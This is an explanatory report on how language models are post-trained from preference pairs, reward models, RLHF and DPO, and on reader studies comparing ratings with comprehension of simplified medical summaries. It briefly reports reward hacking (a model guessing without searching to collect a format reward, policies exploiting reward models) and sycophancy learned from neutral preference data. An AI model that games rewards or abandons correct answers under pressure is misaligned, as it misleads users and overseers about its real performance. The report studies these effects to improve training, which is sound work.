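# Task outcomes and expert judgements versus general human preferences as training signals for language models

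## General preference data, task signals and how each trains a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict huge amounts of existing text. The resulting model can continue a document but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Then they train it on judgements of which of two answers is better or whether an answer succeeded.

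The most familiar form of judgement is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt, labelled to show which is better. In generic preference data, the prompts are a mix of everyday requests, and crowd workers, ordinary users or another model judge the overall quality of the answers. A developer building a model for a particular job can instead take labels from that job, which are called domain-grounded signals. For example, the developer of a model that summarises medical research for patients could test whether readers understood the summaries, ask physicians to choose between them, or log which ones a clinic used. It is an open question when domain-grounded signals train a better model than general preferences do.

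Preference data exists because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a practical reason: both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one.

### From a choice to a score

Training needs a number to push up or down, and a choice between two texts supplies only a direction. Most methods bridge the gap with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

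$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

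A reward model is a model that developers train to predict the label, and whose score they then use to train the language model. They typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to lower this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

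$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-d}\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } d = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, uses one of these, citing several studies in which such models generalised better than plain Bradley–Terry scorers.

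### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The field calls the model in training the policy and writes it $\pi_\theta$. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

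The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. To compute the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, take the logarithm of how many times as probable the new model makes each of its own answers as the starting model did, then average over those answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable loses 0.2 points of reward.

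The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the starting model's, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

The answers in this loop are on-policy data, which means the current version of the model produced them. Lambert considers this important for preference data too, in the looser sense that the answers should come from the same family of models. Each model has its own habits of phrasing, and labels on another model's answers may provide little information about those habits.

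### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious because it needs a second model and a loop of sampling and scoring. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip both and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

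$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing except the probabilities of the two models, and the loss becomes

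$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss before training is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the model and its reference copy are identical and both logarithms are zero. If, after some updates, the chosen answer has gained 2 nats over the reference model and the rejected one has lost 1, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 0.37 times. The model now implies a 57% chance of the recorded choice, and the loss has fallen to about 0.554. With the label reversed, the same changes would give a margin of −0.3 and a loss of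 0.854, and the next update would push in the opposite direction.

Each pair affects the model in proportion to how wrongly the model currently orders it, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly gradually stop affecting training. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer loses 1 nat and the rejected one loses 4, the loss is the same as for any other pair with a 3-nat margin.

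Neither loss depends on whether the label came from a crowd worker, a physician, a quiz or a coin flip. $y_w$ is the answer labelled "better". *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, uses a method called delta learning, based on the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one. In about half of the pairs for one of its models, authorship alone determines the label, with the answer from a large model (Qwen3-32B) always chosen and the answer from a tiny model (Qwen3-0.6B) always rejected.

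Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained a model on those pairs and then tested it for sycophancy, here meaning abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, and eleven wordings of the objection. The model gave way roughly 12% of the time before either training run, 35% after training on the pairs, and 0.6% when they swapped the two columns and trained again. Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in the full dataset in which a user corrects a fact, about 0.004% of the total, and none of them showed the behaviour, so the model had picked up a difference between the two authors that nobody meant to label.

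### What the generic datasets contain

Four collections recur in the literature, and they differ most in who did the judging.

Anthropic released HH-RLHF in April 2022, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model about any text task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate collection, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The core set holds 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness, and later batches added 76,000 more. Anthropic largely left the workers to decide what "helpful" meant. When the team vetted its Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

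*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, October 2023) is a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4 instead of humans. Its 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets, and four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These scores are easily turned into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The dataset yields 340,025 pairs, far more cheaply than human labellers could, but the labels contain GPT-4's errors and biases, including a known bias towards its own style.

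Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in spring 2023, collects votes from the public. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. Like Anthropic's crowd workers, these voters judge answers to their own questions, but anyone can vote, and nobody checks what they know about the subject.

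*HelpSteer3-Preference*, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, relies more on expertise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. A little under half of the samples are general requests. For the rest, annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual samples, which cover 13 languages. Three to five people judged every pair on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse" and justified their rating in a sentence or two. The team discarded samples on which the annotators disagreed widely.

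The texts differ as much as the judges. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of how it post-trained an open model, compares three of the sets. The preferred answers averaged 79 tokens in HH-RLHF, 439 in HelpSteer3 and 1,055 in the Arena data, where the rejected answers averaged only 624. Voters may prefer longer answers, or the better models may write more, and the averages cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the votes used to train a reward model contain the correlation between length and preference.

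All four collections are still in use or have direct descendants. For example, NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on HelpSteer3 and Arena votes, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds more recent human preferences to the same two sources. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, published by October 2026, describes an "alignment teacher", a specialist model that NVIDIA trained mainly by RLHF on a blend that includes newly collected preference data. The final model learns from this teacher and from specialists for reasoning, software agents and vision.

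Outside the largest laboratories, people more often reuse existing preference data and reward models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses Olmo 3's DPO pairs unchanged. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models, still includes the 2022 HH-RLHF comparisons in its training mixture. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million pairs using model judges guided by human labels, and released reward models that others now use off the shelf. Chang and colleagues used a Skywork model to score their own model's new answers to 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, discarding the dataset's original answers and labels. On two automated tests of open-ended writing, their model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

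These pipelines already use both task signals and general preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* trains its model in 21 environments, from mathematics to safety, most with task-specific rewards, before a final stage of RLHF. General preferences provide a training signal for qualities that have no check, such as whether a story is engaging.

### Turning a task signal into a label

Unit tests can't check a medical summary, but researchers can quiz its readers. Suppose a model has written two plain-language summaries of an abstract about a blood-pressure drug trial. Summary A is short and reassuring. Summary B is longer and gives the number of strokes in each group. A researcher randomly assigns 50 patients to read each summary, and all 100 take the same five-question quiz. Each patient reads only one summary so that what they learn from one doesn't affect their score on the other. Say that readers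 of A average 2.9 correct answers and readers of B average 3.8.

The quiz score is an outcome signal, a label based on what happened after someone used the answer. The simplest way to use it is to make a preference pair, with B chosen and A rejected, and train on the pair with DPO. Advertisers can pair two ads by their click rates in the same way. Converting scores to pairs discards the size of the difference, so a gap of 0.9 questions and a gap of 3 produce identical labels. With few readers, chance can also reverse the order.

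The researcher can keep more of the information by setting a pass mark. If four right answers count as a pass, each patient supplies a yes/no label. Say 30 of B's 50 readers pass and 18 of A's. A reward model for such labels outputs a probability $p$ of success for a single text, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss that Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, give for correct and incorrect solutions:

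$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $z$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A model that fits these hundred labels well will output about 0.6 for B and 0.36 for A. RLHF can then use that output as the reward for new summaries that no patient has read.

Experts supply labels either by choosing between answers or by correcting one. A physician who chooses between summaries A and B produces the same kind of preference pair as a general annotator. A correction produces a more specific pair. If B says that the drug "prevents strokes" and the physician changes this to "lowered the number of strokes from 4 to 3 in every 100 patients", the corrected summary becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. Because the two differ in a single sentence, nearly all of the training signal concerns the mistake.

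Experts can also write down their judgement in advance. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives an example from tool use, where the reward is the share of required criteria the model met, minus a deduction for prohibited content.

The last kind is the acceptance signal, a record that a user or expert kept, edited or rejected what the model proposed. If a nurse preparing a leaflet is offered summary A and uses it unchanged, the log records a yes. There is no second summary to compare it with, so the pair formula does not apply directly. Developers can fit the yes/no loss above, or use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert describes as designed for single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Acceptance data is easy to collect because people produce it during ordinary work, but a yes may reflect the nurse's hurry rather than the summary's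 quality.

When a result arrives within seconds, developers can use it directly as the reward instead of training a reward model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* includes 2,847 competitive-programming problems for which a machine compiles the model's program, runs it against tests, and returns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The simplest version, which Chang and colleagues used for web-search tasks, subtracts the average from each reward. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training reinforces each success with a weight of +0.75 and discourages each failure with a weight of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When Chang and colleagues screened search questions, the model always solved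 31.4% of them and never solved 15.5%.

Quizzing patients on the summaries they read takes weeks, so no one can run this training loop with real patients. Developers first have to turn the quiz results into preference pairs or use them to train a reward model.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

A physician's choice between two medical summaries differs from an Arena vote in both the text and the judge. If a model does better after training on physicians' choices, either difference or both could be the cause. Adding a quiz changes another property of the label, because someone then observes a result. Experiments can vary these properties one at a time.

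**Domain match** is whether the texts come from the target task. An experiment by Cui and colleagues nearly isolates its effect. They trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three older sets, one of which consists of human comparisons of summaries. Accuracy at predicting people's choices between summaries rose from 66.8% to 74.0%. On a fourth set, which contains answers to questions with web research and which neither model was trained on, accuracy barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.2%. The comparison is not clean, because the extra pairs also added human judgements, while UltraFeedback's came only from GPT-4. Still, if human judgement in general had produced the gain, accuracy should have improved on the web-research set too.

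The second property is **who judges**. Bai and colleagues had Anthropic's researchers label about 320 comparisons that crowd workers had already labelled, answering the same question. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where random labelling would give 50%. Only the judges differed, but the result doesn't show which group was right, since neither saw what the answers led to.

The third distinction is whether a judgement reflects an **observed result or prediction**. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links led nowhere. They gave immediate ratings, which are judgements made right after reading an answer, before its consequences are known. In effect, they predicted that the link would be useful, which they could have checked by clicking it. If the same worker clicked the link and then chose again, the second choice would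 be a hindsight rating, a judgement made after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them. The text and the judge are the same for both ratings, and only what the judge has seen changes.

Most real datasets change several of these together. The code portion of HelpSteer3 has programming prompts and uses professional programmers as annotators, so comparing it with the general portion cannot isolate the effect of either. Its labels are also opinions about code rather than test results. For a developer who wants medical summaries that patients understand, the signals described so far compare as follows.

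| Label | Text from the target task? | Who judges | Result observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena vote | No, except by chance | Ordinary user | No |
| UltraFeedback score | No, except by chance | GPT-4 | No |
| Crowd worker picks the clearer medical summary | Yes | Non-expert | No |
| Physician picks or corrects a summary | Yes | Expert | No |
| Nurse uses a summary in a leaflet | Yes | Working user | Its use, but not the patient's understanding |
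| Patients take a quiz | Yes | Answer key | Yes |

### Proxies and overoptimization

Every label in the table is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal and can diverge from it. Lambert calls preference data a proxy for values that no one can express as a formula, and the reward model is in turn a proxy for the people who gave the preferences. Errors can enter at either step. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models gave a much higher score to a confident, subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work than to an honest admission of ignorance.

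Training makes such errors worse because it favors whatever scores well. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so far that performance on the real goal gets worse. To look for early signs of this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher, so part of the apparent progress existed only in the reward model used for training. This does not prove that the answers got worse, since the second reward model is also a proxy, trained on comparisons from the same crowd workers.

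The problem persists with better models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger one. Chang and colleagues saw something closer to overoptimization in the strict sense when they tried HelpSteer3 prompts in their RLHF stage. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following declined. They eventually put RLHF last in their pipeline so that the policy would spend less time optimizing a reward that is so easy to game.

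Task signals have the same weakness. In their web-search stage, Chang and colleagues at first gave the model a small reward for putting a final answer in the required format, but removed it after the model learned to get the reward by guessing without searching. The patients' quiz could be exploited in a similar way, since a summary that stated the answers to its five questions but left out the drug's side effects would get a perfect score.

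## Reader studies that measure both ratings and comprehension

Testing readers' comprehension takes far longer than asking for their opinion of a text, and the extra effort is wasted if both methods lead to the same choice of text. Several research groups have therefore done both with the same readers, though none trained a language model on the answers. Most of their studies keep the texts and readers fixed and vary only whether the label is an opinion or an observed result. They therefore isolate the third property from the previous section and reveal little about domain match or expertise.

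Studies often collect only readers' opinions. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked scientists from other fields to compare summaries of computer science papers with versions simplified by GPT-4o-mini. The readers judged the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, but their comprehension was not tested.

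### Seven versions of fifty abstracts

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, measured both how readers rated summaries and how well they understood them. They randomly chose 50 abstracts from a collection of biomedical papers with human-written lay summaries, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. One prompt set no goal, four each asked for one of simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source, and the last asked for all four. Including the human-written versions, there were 350 summaries. The researchers sought five readings of each from Mechanical Turk workers, and 150 people took part. All lived in the United States, and none had medical training or had studied biology at graduate level.

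After reading a summary, each person answered three multiple-choice questions about the purpose, methods and findings of the summarised study. Llama 3 wrote the questions, because GPT-4 might have been biased towards its own prose, and the researchers reviewed them. The questions were the same for all seven versions of a summary. Readers then rated the summary from 1 to 5 for simplicity and coherence and, once it was hidden, wrote down whatever they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary beside the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it gave enough background.

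Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries nearly equally. The only significant difference between the human summaries and any GPT-4 version, on any scale, was a lower background rating for the version prompted to be informative. The prompts had little effect on what readers perceived, and the version prompted to be simple got the lowest simplicity ratings of all.

People who had read the human summaries answered significantly more quiz questions correctly. Recall did not differ significantly between versions, although the paper's discussion section counts it as an advantage of the human summaries.

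Preference pairs made from these average ratings would have given a developer almost no training signal, while pairs made from the quiz results would have favoured the human text. Guo and colleagues could not identify what made the human summaries work better. The human summaries may have explained the material more clearly, or the GPT-4 versions may sometimes have left out facts needed to answer the quiz. Lost content is a known problem in automatic simplification. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) gave readers comprehension questions on the output of nine systems. Even with the best supervised system, at least 14% of the questions could not be answered from the simplified text.

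GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the human advantage may not hold for current models. For this report, the mismatch between ratings and comprehension matters more than whether the human or GPT-4 did better.

### Equal averages, informative ratings

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people who rated a summary highly did better on its quiz. They fitted a regression for each of the five rating scales, allowing every participant and every abstract its own baseline score. All five ratings did predict quiz accuracy, with coefficients ranging from 0.037 for simplicity to 0.048 for faithfulness. A rating one standard deviation higher went with about 4 percentage points more accuracy, or about an eighth of a question on the three-question quiz. Judging by the spread of scores in the paper, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1.

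This is compatible with equal average ratings across versions. For example, readers who follow any version easily might give it a 5 and get two questions right, while readers who struggle might give it a 3 and get one right. Ratings would then predict comprehension within each version. But if one version's readers did slightly better on the quiz at every rating level, that version's average rating would not reflect the difference. Only the comparison between versions matters for preference pairs.

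The order of the tasks may also have inflated the link between ratings and comprehension. Readers rated simplicity and coherence after trying the quiz, so those who found the questions hard may have rated the summary lower. Ordinary preference data is collected without a quiz, so its ratings may track comprehension less closely.

Crowd data needs heavy cleaning, and the choice of filter matters. Of 1,750 planned responses, 1,346 were complete. For the regressions, Guo and colleagues kept only 459 of these, dropping anyone who failed an attention check or fell outside the middle 50% of working times. The time rule alone removes half of the data, including the slowest workers, who tended to score higher. The comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346 responses, some of them clearly careless. In 134 responses, people described themselves as experts on the topic, and in about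 half of those they got no question right. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence, but they had screened out everyone with medical training, so careless clicking seems at least as likely.

Regressions on the full set gave similar results, with coefficients between 0.026 and 0.040, so the filter did not cause the weak link between ratings and comprehension.

### Automatic metrics and readability formulas

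Developers could do without both the raters and the quiz if an automatic score predicted comprehension. Guo and colleagues tested ten automatic scores. In the filtered data, only QAEval significantly predicted comprehension. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a question-answering model can find the answers in the summary. Its success is unsurprising because it resembles the readers' quiz. Two measures of coherence narrowly missed significance. ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and SARI, which count words shared with other texts, did not predict comprehension. Neither did BERTScore, which compares meanings, or perplexity, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model.

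Some of those failures may be due to the small sample, since ROUGE, BERTScore and both coherence measures became significant in the full set. BLEU, SARI, perplexity and LENS were not significant in either. LENS is the most relevant of the ten to preference training because its developers trained it on human preferences between simplified texts, which makes it much like a reward model. Its coefficients were 0.006 and 0.008, well below those for readers' own ratings, so in this data it predicted comprehension less well than those ratings did.

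Readability formulas are older and simpler. Flesch–Kincaid, for instance, converts word and sentence length into a US school grade. Guo and colleagues computed three formulas, and all three gave every GPT-4 version an easier score than the human summaries, the reverse of the quiz result. The formulas are still a standard measure. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies in which language models simplified leaflets and similar texts, finds that the models consistently improve readability scores but often miss the recommended sixth-grade level. The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that neither finding is strong evidence of whether patients understand the leaflets.

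Readability formulas do not even match people's opinions well. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 science summaries were to read. Flesch–Kincaid, the most popular formula in the research they surveyed, had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula had a correlation of 0.37. Five language models asked to judge reading ease had correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. A language model is therefore a better substitute for the raters than a formula, but the comparison did not test how well readers understood the summaries.

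The ratings came from *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024), which found another gap between what readers report and what they read. The researchers showed people summaries at three levels of complexity and logged which sections they opened. Readers who knew the topic well skipped more of the plainest summaries, most often the section on the study's limitations, yet said they were as engaging as the complex ones.

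Eye tracking measures reading ease without asking readers for their opinions. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading news paragraphs, either in the original or in a version simplified by language teachers. They correlated how much simplification changed each paragraph's readability score with how much it changed eye movements, such as the time spent on each word. Because both versions have the same content, differences in topic cannot explain the correlation. Traditional formulas, two commercial systems used in schools and language models up to GPT-5 predicted the changes in eye movements poorly. Average word length did as well or better in most tests, and the best predictor overall tended to be surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is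 given the words before it.

Text can be easier to read without being better understood. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies of adult native speakers in which reading ease differed greatly but comprehension scores barely differed. They also warn against treating quiz scores as conclusive, since the scores depend on how hard the questions are and a few questions cannot cover everything in a text.

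### Larger trials of simplified text

Google ran the largest of these experiments. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read short texts in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or in both. The 31 texts covered six subjects, from contracts to medical research, and participants had no background in the subject they read about. They answered two questions with five options after each text. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so a simplification that dropped a tested fact would have lowered its readers' scores.

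Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals (95% confidence interval for the gain: 1.6 to 6.3 points). The gain was largest for medical research texts, at 14.6 points, and was 3.5 points for legal texts. The overall gain persisted when participants could not look back at the text.

Participants also rated their confidence and how easy they found the questions, both on five-point scales. Simplification raised confidence by 0.24 points and ease by 0.33. Confidence rose in most subjects, including some where accuracy improved little, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that it is not a good proxy for comprehension. Overall, though, both confidence and accuracy were higher with the simplified text.

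This doesn't contradict the advantage of human-written summaries in the Mechanical Turk study, because the comparison here is with the original text, not a human simplification. Other trials that also compared against original text have found larger effects. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) cites an experiment by Leroy and colleagues in which simplified health texts raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 59%, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English.

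*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compares the short lay statements that scientists write for their papers in the journal *PNAS* with versions GPT-4 wrote from the abstracts. In the final experiment, 250 people each read five statements, some by GPT-4 and some by scientists. They rated the GPT-4 texts about one point clearer on a seven-point scale and thought they had understood more of them. They then answered one multiple-choice question per text and summarised each study in their own words. They scored significantly higher for the GPT-4 texts on an index combining the two tests.

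That result depends heavily on the written summaries. On the multiple-choice questions alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.112). The estimates work out at roughly 65% correct for readers of GPT-4's texts and 60% for readers of the scientists'. Two OpenAI models graded the summaries without knowing which text the person had read, but they may have given higher scores to answers that echoed GPT-4's wording. Markowitz also chose the 20 pairs in which GPT-4's vocabulary was more everyday than the scientists' by the widest margin, so they show its strongest simplification. His test was more careful in one respect: he had Google's Gemini write each question from both versions, so that either text should have contained the answer. This removes missing facts as an explanation and could be one reason why the human advantage did not reappear.

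All of these studies recruited roughly the readers the texts were meant for. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) tested the same texts on both the intended readers, people with intellectual disabilities, and a control group. For the control group, automatically simplified texts were as hard as the originals or harder on every measure. For the intended readers, automatic simplification helped modestly and affected reading speed as much as manual simplification did. Training on labels from the control group would have steered a model away from texts that helped the intended readers.

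### Personalised summaries in RELAY

In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), model-written text did better than expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, but the readers also had a conversation with the model. Chan and colleagues cite a blinded trial, *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), as evidence that models can match or exceed people on readability and informativeness. They wanted to know whether personalisation would also improve comprehension.

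Fifty people each read six summaries on different topics. For the first three, they marked which medical terms they knew and what extra information they wanted, then read Cochrane's own summary. For the other three, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the study, and it then wrote a new summary from the abstract and the conversation. Medical annotators selected the quiz questions. People averaged 9.03 out of 12 points with Cochrane's summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 lower. Ten people got full marks in the personalised half, so the quiz may have been too easy to measure the whole gain.

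The expert and personalised summaries differed in several ways at once. Everyone read the expert summaries first, because Chan and colleagues feared that talking to the model would teach readers skills that carried over to the expert summaries. Practice with the quiz could therefore have raised the later scores. Scores did not climb steadily within either half, which makes gradual improvement through practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The personalised summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words against 398 for the expert summaries.

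A larger problem is that participants asked the chatbot questions first, so by the time they took the quiz, they had learned about the study from the chatbot as well as from the summary. Thinking up questions may also have focused their attention. Longer conversations did not go with larger gains, though a sample of 50 could easily miss such a link. The experiment supports the combination of conversation and tailored summary, but it can't establish that the summary would have helped by itself. The participants were also not typical. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 had dropped out by the last.

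People rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine scales, by 0.17 to 0.45 points out of 5. But people who gave higher ratings did not score better on the quiz, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.08. Chan and colleagues take this to suggest that perceived quality does not reflect actual understanding, but a sample of 50 people is too small to support so firm a conclusion. At that sample size, an observed correlation of 0.08 is compatible with true values from about −0.20 to 0.35, which includes the weak positive link in the Mechanical Turk data.

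Personalisation also introduced errors. In a separate comparison of models, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader, and its summaries then covered 56% of the questions that readers had asked, up from 43%. However, the abstract supported 95.2% of the simplified claims, down from 97.6%. Passages retrieved from medical papers confirmed 51% of the explanations that the model added, down from 64%, though an unconfirmed explanation isn't necessarily false, since the check used only five short passages. The two GPT models never introduced or amplified biased framing of a social group, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did so in 6.5% of summaries when it received the profile as a first-person life story.

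Neither quiz scores nor ratings would reliably catch these errors. The quiz covers the motivation and results of the original study, so a reader who believes an invented explanation loses no marks. People also rated the personalised summaries as more faithful than the experts' own summaries.

### From reader studies to training labels

The four main experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Texts compared | Average ratings | Comprehension |
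|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Human and GPT-4 summaries | About equal | Human higher |
| Markowitz | Scientists' and GPT-4 summaries | GPT-4 higher | GPT-4 higher on written answers, unclear on multiple choice |
| Guidroz and colleagues | Original and simplified texts | Simplified higher | Simplified higher |
| Chan and colleagues | Expert summaries and chatbot sessions with tailored summaries | Tailored higher | Tailored higher |

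On average, readers did not clearly prefer the text they understood less in any of these experiments. Their ratings agreed at least roughly with the comprehension tests in every experiment but one, where the ratings missed a difference that the tests found. Missing a difference is a milder problem than favoring the less understood text, which the readability formulas did.

Overoptimising for readers' ratings could further weaken the link between ratings and comprehension. These experiments compare texts that nobody had optimised for ratings, and with a correlation of only 0.1, training could easily raise ratings without improving comprehension. The only way to find out is to train a model on the ratings and then test how well readers understand its texts.

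Guidroz and colleagues came closest to such a test, since they tuned their simplifier's prompt automatically. Over 824 rounds, Gemini models rewrote the prompt to raise a score, which was a readability judgement minus a penalty for lost, invented or distorted facts. The researchers had calibrated the readability judge on human ratings of 129 pairs of texts. The score was therefore based partly on opinions and included no quiz results, but the final prompt still improved comprehension. They didn't tune a second prompt on quiz scores, so nobody knows how much more comprehension could have improved. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the readability judge from that of the penalty, which may have prevented the kind of content loss that Agrawal and Carpuat found.

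The choice of texts is another limitation. Human and GPT-4 summaries differ in many ways, whereas on-policy preference pairs contain two answers from the same model. A quiz that detects a difference between human and GPT-4 summaries may not detect one between two GPT-4 summaries. Readers barely noticed the effects of six different prompts, which suggests that differences between summaries from the same model can be small.

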